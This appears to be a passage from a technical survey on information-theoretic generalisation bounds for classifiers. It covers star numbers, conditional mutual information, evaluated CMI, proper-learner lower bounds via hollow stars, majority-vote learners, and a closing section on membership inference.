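A different approach measures how much the set of all classifiers that fit the sample reveals about it. This amount depends on the star number, which Hanneke and Yang (2014) introduced in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* to study algorithms that choose which inputs to have labelled.

A set of inputs is a star set if the class has a central classifier h₀ and, for each input in the set, another classifier that disagrees with h₀ on that input and no other in the set. The star number s is the size of the largest star set, or infinite if there is no largest one. Every shattered set is a star set, so s is at least the VC dimension d, but s can be infinite when d is finite. It is also the largest number of edges that can meet at one vertex of the one-inclusion graph.

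For thresholds, s = 2. Two inputs on opposite sides of the central cut-off form a star set, because moving the cut-off past one of them changes only that input's label. Three inputs cannot form a star set, because at least two lie on the same side, and moving the cut-off past the farther one also changes the label of the nearer one.

The star number s is infinite for intervals. If the central interval contains none of the inputs, a tiny interval around any one input changes only that input's label. Hanneke and Yang find that s is also infinite for rectangles, and for halfspaces in two or more dimensions. In the plane, for example, a straight line can separate any single point on a circle from all the others.

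Restricting a class can make its star number s finite. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and every interval must have width at least w, Hanneke and Yang show that s is between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2, where ⌊2/w⌋ is 2/w rounded down. For w = 0.1, s is between 20 and 22, while the VC dimension is still 2.

### Releasing every consistent classifier

The version space of a realizable sample is the set of all classifiers in the class that fit it. For thresholds, it contains every threshold between the largest input with label 0 and the smallest with label 1. Haghifam and colleagues prove that an algorithm that released the whole version space would reveal at most 2s bits about the coins for every realizable distribution when n ≥ s.

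The reason is that at most s examples determine the version space. Let T be a smallest subset of the sample that has the same version space as the whole sample. Dropping any one example from T must make some new classifier consistent, since otherwise T would not be smallest. That classifier fits the rest of T but is wrong on the dropped example. The inputs in T therefore form a star set centred on any classifier that fits the whole sample, so T has at most s examples. Deleting an example outside T leaves the version space unchanged, so the argument for stable compression schemes applies and gives 2s bits.

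Haghifam and colleagues show that for every class with star number s ≥ 2, there is a realizable distribution for which the version space reveals information of order at least min(s, n). If s is infinite, releasing the version space can therefore reveal a constant fraction of the coins. So the information stays bounded for all distributions and sample sizes exactly when s is finite.

The standard case of failure is the class of point functions, which consists of the single-input classifiers and the constant 0. Its VC dimension is 1, but its star number equals the number of inputs, because each single-input classifier differs from the constant 0 on only one input. As we saw earlier, a list of all consistent classifiers in this class can reveal nearly every coin. Thresholds also have VC dimension 1, but their version space never reveals more than 4 bits on average.

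Many ERMs use the sample only to compute the version space, then choose a hypothesis from it, possibly at random. By the data-processing inequality, such an ERM reveals no more about the sample than the version space does, so its CMI is at most 2s bits. For thresholds, examples include the midpoint rule and choosing uniformly from the gap. Haghifam and colleagues point out that the choice may also account for requirements such as fairness, as long as it doesn't use the sample again.

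The hiding algorithm's output depends on more than the version space. With the same four leading digits and two-digit fingerprints as before, the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 give the threshold 0.506, while 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.521. Both samples have the same version space, the gap from 0.4 to 0.6, but the first fingerprint changes from 00 to 01. The bound of 4 bits therefore doesn't apply, even though the star number is 2.

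A particular ERM can reveal little even when the hypothesis class has an infinite star number. For example, halfspaces in two or more dimensions have an infinite star number, but support vector machines reveal at most 2(k + 1) bits.

For classes with a finite star number s, fixing an order can improve on 2s. Hanneke proved in 2016 that every ERM for a realizable problem has expected true error of order at most (d/n) log(s/d) when n ≥ s. Haghifam and colleagues combine this with the inequality between information and error and conclude that an ERM with a fixed order has CMI of order at most d log(s/d), which depends on the star number only through its logarithm.

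### Parity functions: when only one minimiser is left

An ERM can reveal information through tie-breaking only while several hypotheses tie for the lowest empirical risk. For thresholds on the real line there are always ties, because even a very narrow gap between sample points contains infinitely many cut-offs. Steinke and Zakynthinou describe a problem in which the ties disappear.

The inputs are strings of m binary digits, all equally likely. Each set of positions defines a classifier that outputs 1 exactly when the input has an odd number of ones in those positions. There are 2ᵐ of these parity functions, and the class has VC dimension m. One of them, f*, determines all the labels.

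Any other parity function disagrees with f* on exactly half of the inputs, because some position belongs to only one of the two sets. Flipping the digit there changes the output of only one of the two functions, so it turns an agreement into a disagreement or the reverse. A wrong parity function therefore fits all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and by the union bound, the probability p that at least one wrong function fits them all is less than 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ.

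Whenever none survives, every ERM outputs f*, however it breaks ties. An output that is almost always the same has low entropy. Recording whether it equals f* takes at most p log₂(1/p) + p/ln 2 bits on average, and naming the function when it does not takes at most another pm bits. For n ≥ m, this gives

CMI_D(A) ≤ 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ(n + 1.45) bits

for every ERM A. The bound falls by almost half with each additional example. For m = 10, the values are as follows.

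| Examples n | Bound on the CMI of every ERM |
|---|---|
| 12 | 3.4 bits |
| 15 | 0.51 bits |
| 20 | 0.021 bits |
| 30 | 0.00003 bits |

The general theorem's bound of d ln n + 2 nats is 46 bits for d = 10 and n = 20, more than the trivial maximum of 20 bits. The proof for parities bounds the entropy of the output itself, so it also bounds the unconditional mutual information.

The result depends on the distribution of the inputs. Steinke and Zakynthinou note that the inputs need not be perfectly uniform, and that a little label noise is harmless. But if one position is 0 in every input, no amount of data can show whether that position belongs to the set. Two parity functions then always fit equally well, and an ERM can use the choice between them to reveal one bit about its sample. For an arbitrary distribution, this argument guarantees only that the output carries at most m bits, because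 there are 2ᵐ parity functions.

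## What the VC dimension does bound: the information in the losses

A finite VC dimension limits how much an algorithm's mistakes reveal about its sample. It does not by itself limit how much the whole output reveals, although the output of an ERM that breaks ties by a fixed rule can reveal little. The gap between true and empirical error depends only on which examples a classifier gets wrong, so the later digits of a threshold matter only if they change a predicted label. Evaluated CMI (eCMI) measures only the information in the mistakes.

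### Evaluated conditional mutual information

Draw a supersample Z and coins U as before, train the algorithm on the selected examples, and write down the output's loss on each of the 2n examples. Let L be the resulting list of zeros and ones. Steinke and Zakynthinou define

eCMI_D(A) = I(L; U | Z).

They introduced it to compare CMI with uniform stability, an older condition on how much one training example can change the losses.

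Anyone who has the supersample and the classifier can compute L without seeing the coins. By the data-processing inequality, eCMI is therefore never larger than CMI. The chain rule gives the exact difference:

CMI_D(A) = eCMI_D(A) + I(A(S); U | L, Z).

The last term is the information in the algorithm's choice among classifiers that make exactly the same mistakes on the supersample.

The earlier supersample with the pairs (0.2, 0.7), (0.4, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.8) shows both parts. The hiding algorithm outputs a different threshold for each of the eight training samples, so its CMI on this supersample is 3 bits. Five of those thresholds lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and make no mistakes on the six inputs. The other three lie between 0.2 and 0.4 and mislabel only the input 0.4. The losses reveal only which of these two groups the threshold belongs to, which is 0.95 bits. The remaining 2.05 bits are in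 digits of the threshold that don't change any label.

For the rule that outputs the smallest input with label 1, each of the three possible outputs makes different mistakes, so the losses reveal all 1.5 bits. The hiding algorithm reveals more than this rule through its output but less through its losses.

The proof that a low CMI implies generalisation uses the output only through its losses on the supersample. The same proof therefore gives

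|E[L(A(S)) − L̂(A(S))]| ≤ √( 2·eCMI_D(A)/n ).

If the output never makes a mistake on its training sample, its expected true error is at most eCMI/n, with eCMI in bits. When it does make mistakes there, Hanneke and Wang adapt another theorem of Steinke and Zakynthinou to bound the expected true error by twice the expected empirical error plus 3·eCMI/n, with eCMI in nats.

### Counting patterns of mistakes

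**Theorem (Haghifam and colleagues).** Suppose that an algorithm's outputs on samples of size n all lie in a class of VC dimension d ≥ 1. Then for every supersample,

I(L; U) ≤ d ln(6n) nats.

To prove it, fix the supersample. Its labels are then fixed too, so the output's predictions on the 2n inputs determine its losses. The class can label these inputs in at most τ(2n) ways, so L has at most τ(2n) possible values and an entropy of at most ln τ(2n). If 2n ≥ d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives

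τ(2n) ≤ (2en/d)ᵈ ≤ (6n)ᵈ,

because 2e is about 5.44. If 2n < d, there are at most 2²ⁿ labellings in any case, which is less than (6n)ᵈ.

The theorem allows noisy labels and algorithms that are not ERMs, including randomized or adversarial ones. The class in the theorem is the one that contains the algorithm's outputs, which may differ from the class the algorithm is meant to learn.

For example, Majority-of-Three is improper, but three members of the class determine its predictions. It can therefore produce at most τ(2n)³ loss patterns on any supersample, so its eCMI is at most 3d ln(6n) nats, whichever ERM it uses.

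### Why uniform convergence and a high CMI can coexist

Thresholds label 2n inputs in at most 2n + 1 ways, so any algorithm that outputs thresholds has an eCMI of at most log₂(2n + 1) bits. The table applies this bound to the hiding algorithm with ten-digit fingerprints and uniform inputs.

| Examples n | CMI, at least (bits) | eCMI, at most (bits) | Bound on the expected gap, from eCMI |
|---|---|---|---|
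| 100 | 99.9 | 7.7 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 11.0 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 9,990 | 14.3 | 0.045 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,023 | 20.9 | 0.0054 |

With 1,000 examples, at least 988 of the 999 bits come from the choice among thresholds that label the whole supersample identically. That choice doesn't affect the losses on the ghost examples, so it can't make the empirical error misleading.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis theorem holds despite the hidden digits for the same reason. Its proof also counts only the labellings of 2n fixed examples, so neither guarantee depends on the full description of the classifier.

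Unlike uniform convergence, the eCMI bound covers only the average generalization gap of one algorithm. But it gets tighter if that algorithm produces few patterns of mistakes, or produces some patterns much more often than others.

### A consistent learner that memorises

It is not enough for the true labels to come from a class of low VC dimension. Haghifam and colleagues give an example in which inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the true label switches from 0 to 1 at 1/2. The learner's output gives the correct label on every training input and 1 everywhere else, so it mislabels almost every fresh input below 1/2 and has a true error of 0.5.

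The output mislabels an input below 1/2 exactly when that input is a ghost. Its losses therefore reveal the coin of every pair with at least one input below 1/2, which is three quarters of the pairs. The eCMI is 0.75n bits, the same as the CMI of the earlier memorising algorithm, so the bound on the true error again stays at 0.75 however large the sample is.

The theorem doesn't apply with d = 1, because the outputs are not thresholds. Each output is a classifier that assigns 0 to up to n chosen inputs, and the class of all such classifiers has VC dimension n. For d = n, the theorem's bound is n ln(6n) nats, which is more than the trivial maximum of n ln 2.

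### For consistent learners, low error requires low eCMI

Let h(R) = −R log₂ R − (1 − R) log₂(1 − R), the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability R.

**Theorem (Haghifam and colleagues).** If an algorithm never makes a mistake on its training sample and has expected true error R, then, with eCMI in bits,

R ≤ eCMI_D(A)/n ≤ h(R) + R.

(Their version has 0.96R on the left. The earlier argument that a mislabelled example must be a ghost improves this to R.)

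As n grows, the expected error therefore tends to 0 exactly when eCMI/n does, which is why eCMI is called universal. The theorem holds for every distribution and every consistent learner, proper or improper, and does not involve the VC dimension. CMI is not universal in this sense, since the hiding algorithm's error tends to 0 while its CMI stays close to n bits.

The upper bound follows from the entropy of the losses. The output can't mislabel the training example in a pair, so the losses on that pair have three possible outcomes: no mistake, with probability 1 − R, or a mistake on the first or the second example, with probability R/2 each. The entropy of this outcome is h(R) + R. eCMI is at most the entropy of all the losses, which is at most the sum of these entropies over the n pairs.

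The two sides can be far apart. For a learner with an expected error of 1/n, they allow the following range.

| Examples n | eCMI, at least (bits) | eCMI, at most (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 12.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 15.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 22.4 |

For n = 1,000, knowing only the upper bound lets us bound the error at 1.24% for a learner whose error is 0.1%. We lose a factor of log n because identifying the pair that contains a mistake takes about log₂ n bits, and the proof counts all of them.

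That bound is often much larger than the information actually revealed. For example, the rule that uses the smallest input with label 1 as its cut-off errs only on inputs just above the true cut-off, so an observer who has the supersample already knows roughly where the errors can occur. With continuous inputs, the rule's error is about 1/n, and it reveals less than 2 bits however large n is.

In other cases the information in the losses does grow with log n. In the coupon collector example with 1,000 inputs, suppose an ERM trained on 1,000 examples answers 1 at one of the inputs missing from its sample, so its true error is 0.001. If it picks the missing input at random, the losses reveal about 1 bit, because a mistake shows only that this input was missing. If it computes its choice from the whole sample with a fixed but scrambled formula, the position of the mistake also rules out most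 other samples, and the losses reveal about 7 bits. This second amount grows like log n if the number of inputs grows in step with n.

### The one-inclusion graph

The one-inclusion graph algorithm predicts one input at a time, and its predictions need not come from any class of low VC dimension. Counting labellings therefore doesn't bound its eCMI. But if one hides each of n + 1 labels in turn, it makes at most d mistakes. Haghifam and colleagues use this to prove that, for n ≥ 2d and every realizable distribution, the deterministic version satisfies

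eCMI_D(A) ≤ d ln((n + 1)/d) + 2d ln 2 nats.

For d = 1 and n = 1,000, this is 12 bits and gives an error bound of 1.2%. The direct argument gives 0.1%, so the 1.2% bound also has an extra logarithmic factor.

For point functions, they remove it by randomizing the algorithm. If every training label is 0, the algorithm predicts 1 on a new input with probability 1/(n + 1). If a training label is 1, that example identifies the target, and the algorithm makes no mistakes. If all labels are 0, the inputs are distinct, and the predictions are independent, then the loss on each of the n ghosts reveals its coin with probability 1/(n + 1), so the losses reveal less than 1 bit in total. For classes in general, Hanneke and Wang reached order d with a different improper learner in October 2026.

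### Leaving out one example

Haghifam, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information*, deal with the logarithm by changing the supersample. They draw only n + 1 examples and leave out one at random. The unknown quantity U is now the position of the missing example, which has an entropy of ln(n + 1) nats. For consistent learners, they prove

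R ≤ I(L; U | Z) / ln(n + 1).

A single mistake now identifies the missing example completely, so it reveals ln(n + 1) nats instead of 1 bit. The information needed to name its position grows at the same rate, so the logarithm cancels. If R is constant or shrinks like a power of n, the upper and lower bounds are within a factor of two of each other. For the one-inclusion graph with d = 1 and n = 1,000, this method bounds the error by about 0.21%. For general d, the bound has the optimal order d/n.

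Without consistency, the bound on the expected gap is much weaker, at √(2·I(L; U | Z)), with no n in the denominator. Hanneke and Wang observe that the leave-one-out version has found few applications, perhaps because it is restricted to consistent learners.

We can also leave out one example and measure the information in the whole output instead of the losses. *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization* (2022) predicts that this quantity will be small for large samples, because one example among thousands hardly affects the output. The hiding algorithm is an exception because its stored fingerprints show which example is absent. It therefore reveals nearly the maximum, about 10 bits for 1,000 examples.

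### Measuring predictions or differences in loss

Functional CMI uses the output's predictions on the supersample in place of its losses. With two possible labels, this makes no difference, because predictions and losses can be computed from each other given the true labels. With ten labels, knowing which wrong label was predicted can reveal more than knowing only that the prediction was wrong.

*On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) ranks the resulting bounds from loosest to tightest: functional CMI, eCMI, a version that uses only the difference between the two losses in each pair, and a version that reduces the losses to binary values. The last characterises the gap exactly.

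However, a tighter measure isn't always a better explanation. Suppose we see a consistent learner's losses on one pair but not the examples themselves. The losses reveal the coin if the learner makes a mistake and reveal nothing about it otherwise, so they carry exactly R bits about the coin, where R is the true error. Because this measure equals the true error, it is perfectly tight but can't explain why the error is small. The VC bound on eCMI is looser, but we can calculate it before seeing any data.

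For a large network whose VC dimension exceeds n, the VC bound on eCMI is above the trivial maximum, so one has to estimate the information from repeated training runs. This is easier with the losses than with the full output, which may have millions of parameters, because the estimate for one pair needs only a table of how often each of four loss patterns occurs with each result of the coin toss. Lu and colleagues note that leaving out one example also reduces the work by cutting the number of possible training samples from 2ⁿ to n + 1, although the resulting bound is looser. Haghifam and colleagues report that bounds from the CMI framework are non-vacuous for some modern networks and datasets. Those bounds depend on the data distribution and do not follow from the VC dimension.

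### What eCMI gives up

An eCMI bound covers only the loss in its definition, as Steinke and Zakynthinou point out, while a CMI bound covers every loss between 0 and 1. Suppose the hiding algorithm stores 20-digit fingerprints of 1,000 examples in its threshold, and a second loss is 1 if an input's fingerprint is missing from those digits and 0 otherwise. The average loss is 0 on the training sample but about 0.999 on a fresh input. The 11-bit limit on eCMI is for the 0-1 loss, so it does not bound this gap. The CMI bound does apply, and with a CMI of nearly 1,000 bits it is large enough to allow the gap.

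The quantity measured therefore determines what the bound limits. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), a paper on hallucination, replaces losses with factuality scores. The information in those scores limits how well they can distinguish facts, instead of limiting the generalisation gap.

A low eCMI also gives no protection if someone processes the output further, because processing can raise it. Suppose we use the same threshold t and its stored fingerprints, without looking at the sample again, to build a classifier that answers 0 on an input below t if its fingerprint is on the list, and 1 on all other inputs. This classifier is almost exactly the memorising learner described above, with an eCMI of about 750 bits and a true error of about 0.5. By the data-processing inequality, such processing can't raise CMI, and the CMI of t was already almost 1,000 bits.

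## Whether the logarithmic factor can be removed

An ERM that breaks ties by a fixed ordering has a CMI of at most d ln n + 2 nats. This bound can't reproduce the error rates of the best learners, which have no logarithmic factor. In 2020 Steinke and Zakynthinou conjectured that better learners have a CMI of order d. Proper learners can't achieve this for every class, but an improper learner can if we count only the information in its losses.

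### What the logarithm costs

In the realizable setting, a consistent learner's expected true error is at most its CMI in bits divided by n. For d = 10 and 1,000 examples, the fixed-order ERM reveals at most 90.9 bits, so its expected error is at most 9.1%. The one-inclusion graph algorithm has an expected error of at most 1.0% with the same number of examples. With a million examples, the two bounds are 0.019% and 0.001%. The ratio between them grows from 9 to 19, and it keeps growing with n.

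In the agnostic setting, the logarithm is under a square root. For d = 10, the general CMI theorem bounds the expected gap by 3.5√(d/n) with 1,000 examples and by 5.1√(d/n) with a million. Uniform convergence instead gives a fixed multiple of √(d/n) for all n.

In the realizable setting, a better proof may not remove the logarithmic factor. The coupon collector example showed that an ERM's true error can exceed the optimal error by a logarithmic factor, in which case its CMI must also be large. Removing the factor therefore requires a different learner for some classes.

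### The conjectures of 2020

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Open Problem*, asked whether every class of finite VC dimension has a learner whose CMI is low enough to recover the guarantees of uniform convergence. A low CMI is easy to achieve on its own, since an algorithm that ignores its sample has a CMI of 0. The conjectures therefore also require the learner to fit its data. They say that some constant c works for every class, with d its VC dimension and n ≥ d, in three settings:

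- agnostic: the CMI is at most cd for every distribution, and the learner still matches the √(d/n) rate of uniform convergence
- realizable: the CMI is at most cd, and the expected empirical error on every realizable sample is at most cd/n
- realizable with zero training error: the CMI is at most cd, and the learner makes no mistakes on realizable samples

The rule for thresholds that outputs the smallest input with label 1 reveals less than 2 bits about its sample, which was one piece of evidence for the last and strictest version.

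### The refutation for proper learners

In *On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes*, Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) disproved both realizable versions for proper learners, even when the CMI bound can be any function f(d), however fast it grows. They argue by contradiction.

1. Suppose that every class has a proper learner with a CMI of at most f(d) nats and an expected empirical error of at most cd/n on realizable samples.
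2. The expected true error of any learner is at most twice its expected empirical error plus 3·CMI/n. For this learner, that is at most (2cd + 3f(d))/n.
3. By Markov's inequality, (2cd + 3f(d))/(εδ) examples are then enough for a true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Fix d, and fix δ at 0.005. The required sample size is now a constant divided by ε.
5. For every d, *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* constructs a class of VC dimension d for which every proper learner needs at least order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. As ε shrinks, ln(1/ε) eventually exceeds any constant, which contradicts step 4.

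Markov's inequality gives a poor dependence on δ, but that does no harm here because δ stays fixed while ε shrinks.

In their 2021 paper, Haghifam and colleagues note that the same limitation holds for eCMI. The inequality in step 2 remains true with eCMI in place of CMI, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Removing superfluous digits from a proper learner's output would therefore not solve the problem, because its mistakes alone reveal too much about the sample.

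### The hollow star number

The lower bound in step 5 comes from hollow stars. A hollow star is a set of inputs with a central labelling that no classifier in the class produces, even though the class produces every labelling that differs from it on exactly one input. The hollow star number is the size of the largest hollow star, or infinite if there are arbitrarily large ones. The ordinary star number is defined the same way, except that the class must contain a classifier with the central labelling.

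For example, suppose there are 101 inputs and each classifier outputs 1 on exactly one of them. No classifier labels all the inputs 0, but changing any one of those labels to 1 gives a classifier in the class. The 101 inputs therefore form a hollow star. Adding the constant 0 classifier to the class reduces the hollow star number to 2.

Let the true classifier output 1 only at an input i*, which has probability 0, and let the other 100 inputs be equally likely. Every example in the sample then has label 0. A proper learner must output 1 somewhere, and i* is the only input where this adds no error, but the learner cannot tell i* from the other inputs missing from the sample. With 300 examples, about five of the 100 inputs are missing on average, and the learner picks one of them instead of i* about 80% of the time (averaging over all choices of i*). Its true error is then 0.01. As in the coupon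 collector example, it can be certain of avoiding this error only after seeing all 100 inputs. An improper learner can output 0 everywhere and have a true error of 0 without any data.

To refute the conjectures, we need a single class with hollow stars of every size. One such class, of VC dimension 1, has a domain made up of blocks of 3, 4, 5, … inputs, each with a default input. Every classifier in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input per block, and that input is the default in all blocks except at most one. Each block is a hollow star because no classifier outputs 0 on all of its inputs.

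To check the VC dimension, consider two inputs:

- Two inputs in the same block can't both have label 1.
- Two default inputs in different blocks can't both have label 0, because only one block may depart from its default.
- For the same reason, two non-default inputs in different blocks can't both have label 1.
- If one input is a default and the other is a non-default input in a different block, the default can't have label 0 while the other has label 1.

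So the class shatters no pair.

In this class's block of 251 inputs, we can give i* probability 0 and make the other 250 equally likely. With n = 1,000, any consistent proper learner then has an expected true error of at least about 0.31% for at least one choice of i*, so it reveals at least about 3.1 bits. With a million examples and a block of 110,001 inputs, it reveals at least about 8.4 bits. The lower bound grows in proportion to log n, although the VC dimension is 1. So for this class, no consistent proper learner can improve on the fixed-order ERM by more than a constant factor.

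Many familiar classes have small hollow star numbers: 2 for thresholds, 3 for intervals and k + 2 for halfspaces in k dimensions. In the plane, the four corners of a square form a hollow star if the ends of one diagonal have label 1 and the ends of the other have label 0. No line separates the two diagonals, but if any one label is changed, a line can separate one corner from the other three. The ordinary star number, which requires the class to realize the original labelling as well, is infinite for halfspaces in the plane.

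*Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* shows that, under a technical closure condition, some proper learner avoids the factor ln(1/ε) exactly when the hollow star number is finite. The learner takes a majority vote and outputs a member of the class that agrees with the vote wherever the minority is small enough. If the hollow star number is infinite, there may be no such member.

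### A majority vote of five

The counterexample does not rule out improper learners, which can reach an expected error of order d/n for every class. Haghifam and colleagues therefore conjectured in 2020 that some learner, possibly improper, has both a CMI of order d and an expected empirical error of order d/n for every realizable distribution.

In October 2026, Hanneke and Wang proved the corresponding statement for eCMI. Their algorithm uses any existing learner as its base learner:

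1. Shuffle the n examples at random.
2. Cut the shuffled list into five parts of n/5 examples each.
3. Add repeats to each part, in a pattern that matches drawing with replacement.
4. Train the base learner separately on each of the five parts.
5. Output the majority vote of the five classifiers.

For step 3, suppose n = 25 and one part consists of the examples a, b, c, d and e. The algorithm draws five numbers from 1 to 25 with replacement and gets, say, 8, 3, 8, 11 and 3. It replaces the three different values, in order of appearance, with a, b and c. The base learner trains on a, b, a, c, b, and the examples d and e go unused. For large n, this procedure leaves out about 9% of each part on average.

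The repeats matter because the base learner's guarantee holds for independent draws from a distribution. A part of a shuffled list never contains the same list item twice, so its items are not independent draws. After the adjustment, each part is distributed exactly like n/5 independent draws from the n training examples, so the guarantee applies even if an adversary chose the supersample.

**Theorem (Hanneke–Wang).** Suppose that the base learner, when trained on m examples, has an expected true error of at most R(m) for every realizable distribution. Then for every realizable supersample, the majority vote satisfies

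eCMI ≤ 1920·n·R(n/5) bits,

and its expected empirical error is at most 5R(n/5).

If R(m) is of order d/m, the eCMI is of order d and the expected empirical error is of order d/n. Hanneke and Wang use Majority-of-Three as the base learner, so the final classifier is a vote among classifiers that are themselves majority votes. The one-inclusion graph algorithm also works as the base learner.

### How voting removes the logarithm

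Once the supersample is fixed, only the coins, the shuffle and the pattern of repeats are random. The shuffle and the repeats are independent of the coins, so conditioning on them can't reduce the information the losses give about the coins. The eCMI is therefore at most the sum, over all 2n inputs, of the entropy of whether the vote is wrong on that input, given the shuffle and the repeats.

If an event has probability q, the entropy of whether it happens is at most q·log₂(4/q). The logarithm in this bound is the source of the unwanted factor. Suppose a classifier has a 1/2,000 probability of being wrong on each of 2,000 inputs. The 2,000 entropies add up to about 12.4 bits. Now suppose a mistake requires two such classifiers, independent of each other, to be wrong on the same input. The probability of a mistake on each input falls to 1/4,000,000, and the total entropy falls to about 0.01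 bits.

The voters are independent in this sense because they train on separate parts, whose contents depend on separate coins. But their mistakes need not be spread evenly, so the proof sorts the inputs by how often a voter gets them wrong, as in the error bound for Majority-of-Three. Let M be the expected number of mistakes that one voter makes on the supersample outside its own part. By Markov's inequality, the expected number of inputs on which it errs with probability above 2⁻ʲ is at most 2ʲM. Squaring a probability of about 2⁻ʲ gives about 2⁻²ʲ, so each of these inputs contributes entropy of order j·2⁻²ʲ. Together they contribute at most order

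2ʲM · j·2⁻²ʲ = M·j/2ʲ.

The sum of j/2ʲ over all j is 2, so the total is of order M. Without the squaring, the factor 1/2ʲ would be missing and the sum would not converge.

We still have to bound M. The voter's training set is n/5 independent draws from the training sample, so the voter makes at most nR(n/5) mistakes on that sample on average. The voter doesn't depend on the coins that separate training examples from ghosts outside its own part, so on average it makes as many mistakes on those ghosts as on the training examples paired with them. Therefore M is at most 2nR(n/5), which is of order d for a good base learner.

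### Why five voters and not three

The bound on M does not cover the inputs in the voter's own part. In that part, the coins determine both which inputs the voter trains on and which are ghosts, and in the worst case the pairs could be arranged so that the voter is often wrong on the ghosts.

Suppose one voter is always wrong at some input in its own part. With three voters, the majority is wrong whenever either of the other two is also wrong, which has probability of order p instead of p², so the logarithmic factor returns. With five voters, the majority is wrong only if at least three voters are wrong, and at least two of those must be among the four that trained on other parts. Those four are independent, and the bound on M applies to them at this input, so the probability of a mistake is again of order p².

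Three voters are enough if the supersample is a random draw from D instead of the worst possible one. The ghosts are then fresh examples, and the base learner's guarantee covers them in every part. If its expected empirical error is also at most R(m), Hanneke and Wang show that a plain Majority-of-3 satisfies

eCMI_D ≤ 192·n·R(n/3) bits.

This version needs no shuffling or repeats. It is enough to bound the expected true error, because that error depends only on random supersamples.

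### The size of the constants

The one-inclusion graph algorithm has R(m) ≤ d/(m + 1). With this base learner, the eCMI is below 9,600d bits for five voters and 576d bits for three. Since eCMI never exceeds n bits, the five-voter bound is informative only when n > 9,600d. It is smaller than the older counting bound for ERMs, d·log₂(2en/d), only when n is above about 10²⁸⁸⁹ times d. The theorem settles the order of growth, but the counting bound is much smaller for any realistic sample.

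The same holds for the error rate. For the five voters, twice the empirical error plus 3·eCMI/n is about 20,000·d/n, whereas the base learner's error is at most d/n. The proof also starts from that d/n rate, so it shows that information bounds can express the optimal rate but doesn't independently explain why the rate is possible.

Hanneke and Wang point out that their proofs use only the pattern of right and wrong answers, so the proofs also cover problems with more than two labels. For those problems, the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension, which determines learnability, replaces the VC dimension.

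### The information in the full output

Hanneke and Wang leave open whether any learner has a CMI of order d for every class. Voting doesn't limit superfluous information in the output. For example, the majority vote of five thresholds is the middle one. If the base learner is the hiding algorithm, with fingerprints long enough to identify single examples, the middle threshold still contains the fingerprints of one whole adjusted part. For n = 1,000, an adjusted part contains about 181 different examples on average, so the CMI is about 181 bits. The eCMI is at most 11 bits, because the output is a threshold.

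A better base learner avoids this problem for thresholds, and the rule that outputs the smallest input with label 1 doesn't need voting. For a general class, a proof would have to control the whole voted classifier, including its predictions on inputs outside the supersample.

The refutation for proper learners does not rule out positive results for particular classes. Haghifam and colleagues ask whether every class with a finite dual Helly number has a proper learner with bounded CMI and an expected empirical error of order 1/n. Support vector machines have both properties for halfspaces. The dual Helly number is the smallest k such that every set of labelled examples that no classifier in the class fits has a subset of at most k examples that also can't be fitted. For finite classes, it equals the hollow star number.

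### Noisy labels

The refutation does not apply to the agnostic conjecture. It relies on a learner whose error falls like 1/n in realizable problems, while the agnostic conjecture requires only a rate of √(d/n). Every ERM achieves that rate up to a constant, so a proper learner can achieve it.

The proof by Hanneke and Wang does not carry over either. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses and the base learner is an ERM for thresholds. As the cut-off moves along the line, the number of mistakes changes like a random walk, and its minimum can fall almost anywhere. The predictions on a substantial fraction of the 2n inputs therefore remain uncertain, even after voting, and summing their entropies gives a bound of order n bits. The actual eCMI is at most log₂(2n + 1) bits. The sum is much larger because neighbouring predictions are nearly always the same, so it counts the same uncertainty many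 times.

The logarithm can be removed from the generalisation bound without reducing the CMI. According to a 2020 paper by Haghifam and colleagues, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues combined CMI with chaining that year and obtained an expected gap of order √(d/n) for deterministic algorithms. Chaining weights the information at each level of refinement by how much it can affect the losses, whereas ordinary CMI counts all information equally.

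Even if the eCMI were of order d, the existing theorems would not give the best agnostic rates. Mathiasen and colleagues obtain an excess error of order √(L*·d/n) + d/n at a fixed confidence level, where L* is the lowest true error in the class. The general eCMI theorem gives only √(d/n), which is larger when L* is small. The inequality with twice the empirical error is loose when L* is larger. If L* is 0.1, a good learner's empirical error is also about 0.1, so the bound stays near 0.2 however many examples there are.

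*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (November 2026) still uses the counting bound on the information in the predictions of learners that output members of a VC class. Whether some agnostic learner can reduce this information to order d appears to remain open.

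## Low information, privacy and membership inference

A low CMI limits the gap between an algorithm's empirical error and its true error. Patients whose blood tests are in the sample have a different concern, which is what a stranger could learn about them from the published classifier. Privacy in the everyday sense is lost when somebody learns a fact that a person wanted to keep to themselves. CMI measures only how well an observer who already has all 2n records can tell from the algorithm's output which n of them it used.

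### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a given example was in the training sample. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the sample attended the same addiction clinic. *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓₚ Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam et al., 2025) models the attacker as a tracer, which receives the learning algorithm's output and one candidate example and labels the example "in" or "out". The tracer's false-positive rate is the probability that it labels a fresh example "in". Its recall is the expected number of training examples it labels "in".

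The observer in the definition of CMI has an easier task than the tracer, because the observer sees both members of every pair and knows that exactly one was used, while the tracer sees a single candidate that may or may not come from the sample. A successful tracer therefore implies a high CMI. If the tracer rarely answers "in" for fresh examples and does so for just one member of a pair, that member is almost certainly the training example, which reveals the pair's coin flip. Voitovych and colleagues prove that a recall of m, with a false-positive rate of at most ξ/(n log₂ n) for some ξ below 1/2, implies a CMI of at least m − 3ξ bits.

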